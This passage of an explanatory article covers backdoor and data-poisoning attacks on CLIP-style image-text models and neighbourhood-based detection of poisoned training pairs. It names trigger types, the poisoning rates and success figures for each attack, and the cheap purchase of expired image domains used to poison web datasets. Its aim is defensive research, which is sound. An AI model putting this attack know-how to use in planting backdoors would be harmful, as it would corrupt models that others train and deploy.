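# Detecting poisoned training pairs and backdoors in CLIP-style image-text models

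## How image-text training works and how poisoned pairs enter it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, is a method for training a model to relate images to text. CLIP models learn from web images and their captions, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Once trained, they can sort images into categories chosen after training. Other groups, including the open-source project OpenCLIP, have trained similar models on public data, and many larger systems that handle both images and text build on CLIP.

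Anyone who can publish on the web can in principle add material to such training data. Doing so to change the model's behaviour is called data poisoning, and its best-known form is the backdoor. The attacker places a mark, the trigger, on a few hundred training images whose captions name a chosen concept, the target ("banana" in most experiments). The trained model handles ordinary images normally but matches any image that carries the trigger to the target. One type of defence searches the training data for these poisoned pairs, using the traces they leave in the vectors the model computes for images and captions.

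### Two encoders and a shared space

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model scales every embedding to a vector of length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Images and captions share one space, and the embedding of a dog photograph should end up near the embedding of "a photo of a dog".

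Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. A batch contains $N \times N$ possible combinations of image and caption, of which $N$ are real. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original models to raise the similarity of the real combinations and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ others. Write $u_j$ for the embedding of image $j$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of its caption. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

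$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{u_k\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right]
$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $j$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $j$, out of all images in the batch. If both were 1 for every pair, the loss would be zero.

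The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. Suppose an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with a rival. At $\tau = 0.07$, the starting value in the original training, the true caption gets about four times the weight of the rival. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, it gets about 22,000 times the weight. The original batches held 32,768 pairs drawn from a collection of 400 million, so the model had to pick each image's caption out of 32,768 candidates.

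The loss rewards agreement between an image and its paired caption, whether or not the caption describes the image. An image encoder can therefore lower the loss on poisoned pairs by learning to associate a checkerboard patch with "banana", just as it lowers the loss on clean pairs by learning to recognise bananas.

To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per category ("a photo of a banana", "a photo of a dog"), computes the embeddings, and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples from the test's own training set. The best original CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

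A backdoor is visible in the same embedding space. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 500 ImageNet pictures with copies that carried a trigger. The average cosine similarity (converted here from the paper's distance measure) between a picture and its copy was about 0.8 in a model trained on clean data and about 0.19 in a poisoned model. In the poisoned model, the trigger outweighed nearly everything else in the picture, and the triggered copies formed a separate cluster.

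### What each side can do, and how to score the contest

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on image-text models. Later work has largely kept their threat model, in which the attacker can add or alter a small number of training pairs but cannot control the training run or how people later use the model. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, assume the attacker knows more, including the model's architecture and training settings, but still cannot control the training run.

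The defender holds the data and controls the training. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate (the share of training pairs that are poisoned), or which pairs are bad. The defender therefore cannot search for a known patch, or simply delete the worst 300 pairs when the true number might be 30 or zero. Some patterns in web data also behave like a backdoor though nobody planted them. The defender can realistically aim to give every pair a suspicion score, with the poisoned ones near the top. The problem is different when an attacker trains a model and publishes it finished, because the victim has no training data to inspect.

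Clean accuracy is the model's zero-shot accuracy on ordinary test images. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target; Bansal and colleagues exclude images that already show the target. Suppose the target is "banana" and none of 100 test pictures shows one. If the model labels 60 correctly, its clean accuracy is 60%. If it labels 95 of them "banana" after the trigger is added to each, the attack success rate is 95%. A competent attack leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so routine testing does not reveal it.

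Suppose this toy model's training set had 12 pairs, two of them poisoned, and a detector gave the poisoned pairs suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6. One clean pair scored 0.7 and the other nine scored below 0.5. If the defender flags everything above 0.55, the detector catches both poisoned pairs, a true positive rate (TPR) of 100%, and wrongly flags one of the ten clean pairs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 reduces the FPR to zero but halves the TPR. Because each cut-off gives a different compromise, researchers either report the FPR at a fixed TPR, often 95%, or use a figure that covers all cut-offs, the AUROC, which is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The AUROC equals the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean pair. In the toy set, the poisoned pair scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible comparisons, so the AUROC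 is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the poisoned pairs are. If 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, a detector with a false positive rate of 10% flags about 300,000 clean pairs.

### Triggers, captions and single-image attacks

The trigger in most early work is a patch. Carlini and Terzis used a 16 by 16 pixel checkerboard on 224 by 224 pixel images, about half a percent of the area. Other triggers cover the whole picture. A blended trigger is a second image laid faintly over the first. A filter trigger shifts the colours, as the photo filter "Nashville" does. SIG adds a periodic pattern, WaNet warps the picture slightly along a grid, and BLTO uses an image generator to produce the trigger. A human reviewer can easily see a patch but may mistake a warped or filtered photograph for an ordinary one. Subtle triggers are not necessarily harder to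 catch for a detector that works on embeddings, because any successful trigger has to move the image's embedding towards the target. However, some later attacks optimise the trigger against the detector itself.

An attacker can poison image-text pairs with or without changing their captions. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to arbitrary images and replaces their captions with ones that name the target. This gives the defender a second clue besides the trigger, because the image and text disagree, as when a street scene has a caption about a banana. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target, so only the trigger is out of place. This makes the attack less effective. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in roughly 3 million, Bansal and colleagues measured attack success of about 84% for the clean-label version and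 above 99% for three dirty-label attacks.

A dataset may also contain several triggers, planted by one attacker or by several who are unaware of each other. The triggers can share a target or each have their own.

Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker chooses one image for the model to misclassify and adds copies of it to the training data with various captions about the target. The attack affects only that image. It leaves a handful of near-identical pictures in the data, with captions that all describe something the pictures do not contain.

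Huang and colleagues ran all of these attacks on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a public collection of about 3 million captioned web images, and searched coarsely for the lowest poisoning rate at which each worked well. They tried two image encoders, the older convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Attack | Change to the pair | Poisoning rate | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 |
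|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Small checkerboard, new caption | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label patch | Small checkerboard, caption kept | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Filter (Nashville) | Colours, new caption | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | Slight distortion, new caption | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Blend | Faint second image, new caption | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | Regular pattern, new caption | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
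| Generated trigger (BLTO) | Output of an image generator, new caption | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | Patch, filter or warp, new caption | 0.1% | 79.5% | 28.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | Patch, filter or warp, new caption | 0.1% | 74.7% | 36.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | One image, many captions | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Dead links had reduced the collection to 2.3 million pairs, so 0.01% of it is about 230 pairs. Clean accuracy with ResNet-50 was around 16 or 17%, far below the 76.2% of the best original CLIP model. These are small research models, and nearly everything known about detection comes from models of this size. Several attacks also barely worked on the vision transformer. Failing to detect a clean-label attack is less dangerous when the attack succeeds 19% of the time than when it succeeds 95% of the time.

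### Three pairs in three million

This line of research began in 2021, when Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on CC3M and, for targeted poisoning, also on a 15-million-image subset of YFCC, a collection of user-uploaded photographs. For each targeted attack, they chose a random image and a random ImageNet category, inserted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs, and counted how many of 32 trained models classified the image as the chosen category. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million, a rate of 0.0001%, succeeded 40% of the time. On the larger dataset, 15 pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

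Backdoors needed more poisoned images because the model has to learn a rule that holds for any picture. Each training run can carry only one backdoor, and the main experiment, which used 150 to 1,500 poisoned images, took roughly 10,000 hours of GPU time. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the training data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Huang and colleagues later reached 100% at the same poisoning rate with their own training settings, so the success rate depends a good deal on the details of the run. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy.

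To save computing time, Carlini and Terzis also tracked how similar triggered images become to one another. In their model, two random images with the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two random images without it. The triggered figure is about five standard deviations above the expected value. The attack is meant to produce this similarity, and a detector can measure it.

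### Why so few pairs are enough

In supervised learning, where a model trains on images with labels from a fixed list, attacks of that period usually needed far more poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis report an average of 1% of the training data for clean-label attacks, and Huang and colleagues give 1% to 10% for supervised attacks in general. CLIP looks at least a hundred times more vulnerable, since attacks on it needed only 0.01%.

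Some of the gap comes from differences in dataset size. When Carlini and Terzis cut their training set from 3 million pairs to 50,000 but kept 300 poisoned pairs, the strength of the attack barely changed, even though the poisoned share rose from 0.01% to 0.6%. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack kept its strength up to about a million training pairs and weakened beyond that. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark for supervised attacks, has 50,000 training images, so poisoning 1% of it means poisoning 500 images, which is not far from 300. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. In fine-tuning runs on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for more than 80% attack success at every size. If the count matters more than the share, a larger dataset gives little protection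 and makes the poison harder to find. For image-text models, though, the direct evidence for this only goes up to 3 million pairs.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of attack. People review supervised datasets, so an attacker there has reason to keep the labels plausible, and the 1% figure refers to attacks that do this. An attacker on CLIP can attach wrong captions because nobody reads hundreds of millions of them. The clean-label attack in the table needed a poisoning rate of 0.07%, seven times that of the dirty-label patch. This is still well below 1%, which suggests that curation and dataset size do not explain the whole difference.

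Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) report in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough to poison CLIP, whereas supervised models need several. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the similarity between image and caption no longer separated poisoned from clean pairs after one pass through the data. Earlier in that pass, the two kinds of pair behave differently. Thousands of cat pictures with captions about cats all push the model in the same direction, so their similarity rises quickly. Few other pairs reinforce a poisoned pair, so its similarity rises more slowly. For a short period early in training, the model therefore still gives poisoned pairs lower similarity, but standard training soon removes this difference.

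Larger models were also easier to backdoor in the 2021 experiments. The backdoor never worked in a network with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked in one with 5 million, and always worked in one with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test models larger than their standard one, so expecting those to be vulnerable too is an extrapolation.

The loss can work against the attacker, because the model can fit a false pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's, which would leave the image encoder unharmed. In Carlini and Terzis's attacks, the captions vary in wording but all concern the target, so moving the image embeddings is easier. As a result, the data contains a set of otherwise unrelated pictures whose captions are all about one subject.

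### Poisoned pairs through expired domains

All this assumes that an outsider can get pairs into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how. Large public datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of captions and image web addresses, partly for copyright and storage reasons, so everyone who trains on them has to download the images themselves. Some of the domains hosting those images expire after the list is published, and whoever registers an expired domain controls what later downloaders receive from it.

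At July 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues found that less than $60 a year would buy control over at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.08% of CC3M. (Huang and colleagues cite this study but give $10 instead of $60 for the 0.01%.) Newer datasets are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought control over 0.1% of its images, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year.

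Someone who buys a domain controls the images it serves but not their captions, which stay fixed in the published list. This attacker is weaker than the one in the 2021 experiments, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning still works under this restriction. They took images from LAION-400M whose captions already named the desired category and whose domains were for sale, and replaced them with poisoned pictures in their own local copy. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misread the chosen picture in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make an image-safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. These were targeted attacks, and the study did not test a backdoor at that scale.

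Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains per dataset, served only error messages, and in six months logged over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To check whether anyone had already carried out such an attack, they looked for domains that had changed both owners and images. They found one in CC3M, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M, which they followed to August 2022. The search covered two datasets and one route, so it does not rule out poisoning by other means or at later dates.

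Dataset publishers can address the domain problem directly by storing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does. Downloaders can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers' warning, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added hashes. But legitimate websites also resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless. It would also miss any image that was already poisoned when the publisher computed its hash.

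## Scoring an image by how sparse its neighbourhood is

Because hashes miss some poisoned images, a defender also needs a way to judge the training pairs themselves. Huang and colleagues first train a model on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor, and then look for training images whose embeddings have unusually few others nearby. This is outlier detection, which statisticians and data miners have studied for decades. Huang and colleagues use scores from that field without changing them for CLIP.

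### The procedure

The defender works through five steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the whole collection, without trying to remove anything first.
2. Use the trained model to compute the embedding of every image and every caption.
3. Draw a random sample of training pairs, the reference batch. The experiments used 2,048 pairs.
4. For each image, find the $k$ nearest image and caption embeddings in the reference batch and compute a score from the distances. The experiments used $k = 16$.
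5. Sort the images by score. Those at the top are the most suspicious.

None of these steps requires knowledge of the attack. Captions are used only as possible neighbours. The score does not depend directly on whether an image agrees with its own caption, so the method can in principle also find clean-label attacks.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one. For two embeddings of length 1 it follows directly from their cosine similarity:

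$$
d = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}
$$

Identical embeddings are at distance 0, perpendicular ones at about 1.41 and opposite ones at 2.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, an index entry that reproduces the released code's instructions, the program scores every image in a random batch against the other images in that batch. The example there passes in only images, without captions. Comparing each of 2.3 million images with 2,047 others takes about 4.7 billion distance calculations, whereas comparing each with all the rest would take more than 5 trillion, so scoring the collection takes minutes on a few GPUs. Besides saving time, the small batch is necessary for the method to work.

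### Why a poisoned image looks isolated

Training pulls the poisoned images into a tight cluster, away from the clean data. The similarities that Carlini and Terzis measured correspond to a distance of about 0.66 between two triggered images and 1.34 between two ordinary ones. A defender who could see every embedding would expect to look for a small, dense cluster. Huang and colleagues instead look for points with few close neighbours, because a sample of the data contains so few poisoned images that each has almost nothing near it.

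Suppose 230 of 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, a rate of 0.01%. In the full collection, each poisoned image has 229 close companions, but a small random batch rarely contains any of them. If a poisoned image is in a batch of 1,024, the other 1,023 members are all clean with probability

$$
(1 - 0.0001)^{1023} \approx 0.90
$$

In a batch of 2,048, the probability is still about 0.81. In that case, the poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours are all clean images or captions, and all are far away. By contrast, if living rooms make up 2% of the collection, a clean photograph of a living room shares its batch with about 40 others, more than enough to give it 16 close neighbours.

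One or two other poisoned images in the batch make little difference. They take up one or two of the 16 places, and the sixteenth neighbour is still a distant clean point. The detector fails once the batch contains about 16 other poisoned images, because these then fill all the places and the image appears to sit in an ordinary, well-populated neighbourhood. In outlier detection this effect is known as masking. With a batch of $n$ pairs and a poisoning rate $p$, a poisoned image has on average $(n-1)p$ poisoned companions, so masking sets in at a rate of roughly

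$$
p^{*} \approx \frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{16}{2047} \approx 0.8\%
$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which Huang and colleagues used for most of their attacks, a poisoned image is accompanied by two other poisoned images on average, and the chance of 16 or more is below one in a billion. At 1%, the average is about 20. The method therefore depends on poison being rare, which it usually is, since attacks on CLIP need little of it.

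The same formula limits the size of the batch. The instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms are to use as large a batch as possible. A larger batch helps up to a point, because clean images then have closer neighbours and contrast more with poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, however, a batch of about 160,000 would contain 16 poisoned images. If the defender used all 2.3 million pairs as the reference, every poisoned image would have only poisoned images as its 16 nearest neighbours, and the signal would disappear.

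Sampling also thins out rare clean subjects. If 0.01% of the images show a certain species of orchid, two of them are no more likely to appear in the same batch than two poisoned images are. The orchid should still lie near other flowers, while the poisoned cluster has no such related images nearby. But some harmless images are just as isolated, so a high score does not prove an attack. When Huang and colleagues scored CC3M without adding any poison, the high scorers included placeholder pictures, which websites serve in place of photographs they no longer host, still paired with the old captions. They also included a picture of a birthday cake that occurs 798 times, always with the same caption. A batch of 2,048 would contain fewer than one other copy on average, so the cake looks isolated for the same reason that a poisoned image does.

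### From k-distance to SLOF

The simplest score is the k-distance $d_k(q)$, the distance from a point $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. It is larger in sparser regions. Huang and colleagues use it as one of their detectors, with $k = 16$.

Ranking images by k-distance and applying a single cut-off assumes that clean images are about equally dense throughout the space, which is unlikely for web data. If a collection contains many photographs of people and few circuit diagrams, a clean diagram may have a larger k-distance than a poisoned image.

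Local methods deal with this by comparing a point's surroundings with those of its neighbours. In 2000, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues argued in *LOF* that being an outlier is often better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no property. They proposed the local outlier factor, which divides the density around each neighbour by the density around the point itself and averages the results. When estimating density, LOF replaces the true distance from a point to its neighbour with the neighbour's k-distance if the k-distance is larger. This evens out small random differences inside a cluster but requires another round of neighbour searches.

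The simplified version, SLOF, leaves out the smoothing and takes $1/d_k$ as the density. Write $N_k(q)$ for the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. Then

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

A score near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours. A score of 2 means the distance needed to find $k$ neighbours is, on average, twice as large for the point as for its neighbours.

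Suppose $k = 2$ and a suspect image has a k-distance of 0.60. Its two nearest neighbours have k-distances of 0.30 and 0.40, so the ratios are 2.0 and 1.5, and SLOF is 1.75. An ordinary image with the same two neighbours and a k-distance of 0.33 has ratios of 1.1 and 0.825, and a SLOF of about 0.96. A third image, in a sparse but harmless region, also has a k-distance of 0.60, but its neighbours' k-distances are 0.58 and 0.62. The k-distance alone would rank it equal to the suspect, but its SLOF is 1.00.

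Erich Schubert, Arthur Zimek and Hans-Peter Kriegel developed SLOF. According to *Class SimplifiedLOF*, a documentation page for the data-mining toolkit ELKI, the simplification makes results less stable for inliers, the normal points. This flaw matters more here than in many applications because nearly all of the data are inliers. If random variation gives one clean image in a thousand a high score, 2.3 million images produce 2,300 false alarms, ten times the number of poisoned pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

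SLOF also treats $1/d_k$ as a density, which is correct only in one dimension. On a line, a point with twice the $d_k$ of its neighbours has the same number of points spread over twice the length, so its region is half as dense. On a plane, the points are spread over four times the area, so the region is a quarter as dense, and in three dimensions it is an eighth as dense. SLOF gives a score of 2 in all three cases.

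### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Correcting for this requires the dimension of the data around a point, not the number of entries in its embedding. Embeddings with several hundred entries can lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, just as a sheet of paper in a room is two-dimensional although each point on it has three coordinates. The dimension can also differ from one part of the data to another.

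Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures it from the rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance. Suppose a ball of radius $r_1$ around a point contains $V_1$ other points and a ball of radius $r_2$ contains $V_2$. If the data fills $m$ dimensions evenly, then

$$
\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{m}
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
m = \frac{\ln (V_2/V_1)}{\ln (r_2/r_1)}
$$

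If doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4, the dimension is 2, and if it multiplies the count by 32, the dimension is 5. LID is the value of $m$ as the radius shrinks to zero, and it need not be a whole number. With a finite sample the radius cannot shrink to zero, so Huang and colleagues estimate LID from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours with a standard maximum-likelihood formula:

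$$
\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(q) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \ln\frac{d(q,o)}{d_k(q)}\right)^{-1}
$$

$d(q,o)$ is the distance from $q$ to its neighbour $o$. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 0.20 and 0.30. The logarithms are $\ln(0.20/0.30) \approx -0.405$ and $\ln 1 = 0$. Their average is about −0.203, which gives a LID of about 4.9.

The estimate assumes that the data around the point is spread evenly enough for a single growth rate to describe it. An isolated point violates this assumption. If the suspect's two nearest neighbours are at distances 0.58 and 0.60, its estimated LID is about 59, even though the region around it is not really 59-dimensional. The estimate is high because a ball growing around the suspect stays empty until its radius reaches 0.58, then takes in both neighbours with little further growth. A high LID can therefore serve as an outlier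 score, and Huang and colleagues include it among their detectors. However, LID alone does not measure how far away the neighbours are, because doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

### DAO

The dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) combines the two ideas. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues derived it in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) as a general method, with no reference to backdoors. James Bailey also co-wrote the CLIP study.

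Their starting point is a true density ratio. Let $F_q(r)$ be the probability that a random data point falls within distance $r$ of $q$. To find out how much denser the surroundings of a neighbour $o$ are than those of $q$, one compares the two at the same radius, $F_o(r)/F_q(r)$. Take the k-distance of $q$ as the radius. In a sample of $n$ points, about $k$ of them lie within this distance of $q$, so $F_q(d_k(q)) \approx k/n$. By the same reasoning, $F_o(d_k(o)) \approx k/n$. The two are therefore interchangeable, and the ratio becomes

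$$
\frac{F_o(d_k(q))}{F_q(d_k(q))} \approx \frac{F_o(d_k(q))}{F_o(d_k(o))} \approx \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}
$$

The middle expression involves only the neighbour $o$, at two different radii, and LID describes how the count around $o$ grows from one to the other. Averaging over the neighbours gives the score:

$$
\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(o)}
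$$

This is SLOF with each ratio raised to the power of the neighbour's LID. If every LID were 1, the two scores would be identical, and Anderberg and colleagues point out that SLOF in effect assumes this without any theoretical reason. The exponent uses the neighbour's LID rather than $q$'s, so an isolated point's inflated LID estimate does not enter its own score.

If both neighbours in the worked example have a LID of 5, the suspect's ratios of 2.0 and 1.5 become $2^5 = 32$ and $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, and DAO is about 19.8. The suspect has two points within 0.60. Its first neighbour has two within 0.30 and should have about 64 within 0.60, which is 32 times as many as the suspect has.

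| Image | k-distance | Neighbours' k-distances | SLOF | DAO (LID = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 0.60 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 1.75 | 19.8 |
| Ordinary image, same neighbours | 0.33 | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary image, sparse region | 0.60 | 0.58 and 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Both methods rank these three images correctly, and the defender uses only the ranking, so DAO's wider gap (19.8 versus 1.0, compared with SLOF's 1.75 versus 0.96) gives it no advantage here. DAO can change the ranking when the dimension varies from place to place. Suppose image A has to reach 1.3 times as far as its neighbours in a 10-dimensional region, and image B has to reach 1.75 times as far in a 3-dimensional one. SLOF ranks B as more suspicious, but DAO gives A about 13.8 and B about 5.4, so it ranks A first.

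Anderberg and colleagues tested this on 480 artificial datasets. Each contained two clusters of 800 points, one with 8 dimensions and the other with between 2 and 32. When both had 8, DAO did no better than LOF, SLOF or plain k-distance. As the difference in dimension grew, the other three did worse relative to DAO. The AUROC of k-distance dropped relative to DAO's by almost 0.01 for each dimension of difference, while SLOF and LOF lost much less. On 393 real datasets from outlier-detection collections, DAO tended to do better than the others, especially where LID varied more, but the correlation between this variation and DAO's lead over SLOF was only 0.34.

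These results justify trying DAO on CLIP embeddings but do not guarantee that it will outperform the other methods there. The researchers chose the neighbourhood size between 5 and 100 that worked best for each method in hindsight. A defender who does not know which pairs are poisoned cannot do that, and Huang and colleagues fix $k$ at 16. The theory behind DAO also concerns vanishingly small neighbourhoods, whereas 16 neighbours out of 2,048 pairs are nearly 1% of the batch. Finally, the exponent magnifies errors in the LID estimate, which has a standard error of about a quarter of its value with 16 neighbours, even under ideal conditions. If the true LID is 5, a ratio of 2 could easily contribute anything from 13 to 76 to the sum, whereas SLOF would count it as 2. Averaging over 16 neighbours reduces this noise but does not remove it.

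### Isolation forest, a global alternative

Huang and colleagues also test an isolation forest, a detector that consists of many random decision trees and doesn't use neighbours. To build each tree, the program picks a random coordinate of the embeddings, splits the data at a random value between that coordinate's lowest and highest values, and repeats this within each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Outliers tend to end up alone after few splits, so the detector scores a point as more suspicious if it needs fewer splits on average across the trees.

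Five points on a line, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, show why this works. A random first cut has a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.4 and 1.0, which isolates the last point immediately. The point at 0.2 needs at least two cuts because it has neighbours on both sides.

The method is fast and needs no distance calculations, but it measures how unusual a point is relative to the whole dataset. It has no equivalent of the SLOF ratio, so an image from a sparse but harmless region can look as suspicious as a poisoned one. Each split also uses only one coordinate. A poisoned cluster may stand apart only in a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates, and random splits can then take a long time to separate it. K-distance also doesn't adjust for how sparse the surrounding region is, but it uses all the coordinates together.

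### Why the model must already be poisoned

All of these scores need embeddings from a model trained on the suspect data, and the instructions in Ecosyste.ms specify such an encoder. A clean CLIP model from elsewhere has not learned to connect the trigger with the target. It places a street scene with a small checkerboard in one corner near other street scenes, so the image has many neighbours and gets an ordinary score. The image becomes isolated only after training has taught the encoder to give the trigger more weight than everything else in the picture.

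Poisoned images are therefore harder to find when the backdoor hardly works, because they stay closer to the clean ones.

This method requires the defender to train two models. The first is used only to score the pairs and should not be deployed, because it contains any backdoor that was in the data. The defender then removes the most suspicious pairs and trains a second model on the rest. The extra training run is practical for CC3M, but for a collection of hundreds of millions of pairs it can take as much compute as training the final model. The scoring itself takes little compute by comparison.

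By default, the code assumes that a random batch has the same poisoning rate as the full collection. This assumption fails if someone collects only suspicious images and scores them against one another, because the triggered images then have each other as neighbours and look normal. The code therefore also accepts a separate reference set. A small set of images known to be clean would remove this masking problem at any poisoning rate, because it would contain no poisoned neighbours. The defender would have to verify a few thousand pairs by some other means, such as manual review, and the pairs would have to be varied enough that ordinary images still have close neighbours among them.

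## How accurately neighbourhood scores find poisoned images

Nobody knows which pairs in real web data are poisoned, so Huang and colleagues poisoned some themselves. Their training code records which pairs it altered, where it put the trigger and which caption it attached. After training, they scored every image and checked the ranking against that record. They did this for all ten attacks listed earlier on 2.3 million CC3M pairs, with both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

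The AUROC figures are percentages, so 97% means 0.97. Small differences near 100% matter in a collection with about 2.3 million clean images. At 97%, a poisoned image ranks behind, on average, 3% of the clean images, or about 69,000. At 99.9%, it ranks behind about 2,300.

### Results by attack and encoder

SLOF and DAO reached between 97% and almost 100% on all ten attacks with ResNet-50, including the clean-label attack and those that warp or filter the pictures. Both scores did worse with ViT-B/16, by an amount that depended on the attack.

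| Encoder | Attack | Attack success | AUROC of DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | All ten attacks | 67% to 100% | 97% to almost 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Periodic pattern (SIG) | 82.9% | 96.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Warp (WaNet) | 12.2% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Three triggers, several targets | 36.2% | about 86% |
| ViT-B/16 | Blend | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Clean-label patch | 19.0% | about 71% |

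The obvious explanation is that poisoned images don't become isolated when the model has barely learned the backdoor. This fits the clean-label attack. A picture of a banana with a checkerboard in the corner can stay among the other banana pictures and still match its caption, so it moves away from them only if the model learns to rely on the checkerboard. ResNet-50 learned to rely on it, with 95% attack success, and the detectors found the poisoned images. The vision transformer mostly did not learn to rely on it.

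An attack's success rate is a poor guide to how easily its poisoned images can be detected. The warp attack succeeded only 12% of the time, yet DAO found its images about as well as those of the patch attack, which almost always succeeded. The blend attack succeeded 96% of the time, and its images were among the hardest to detect.

One reason may be that attack success is measured on new test images, while the detector scores the images the model trained on. A model can learn to separate its warped training images from the rest without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. An attack can also succeed while barely moving an image in the embedding space. If a triggered street scene has similarity 0.30 with the banana caption and 0.29 with the next best caption, the attack has succeeded, but the image may still lie close to other street scenes. A faint overlay that leaves the original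 scene visible might well have this effect. These are guesses, and testing them would require measuring how far each trigger moves an image.

The blend result is the more worrying of the two for a defender, because its backdoor can work fully even when the blended images rank, on average, behind 15% of the clean collection, or about 350,000 images.

### Why the simplest score often wins

With ViT-B/16, plain k-distance often beat DAO, even though k-distance doesn't adjust for local sparsity and dimension as DAO does. Anderberg and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect this.

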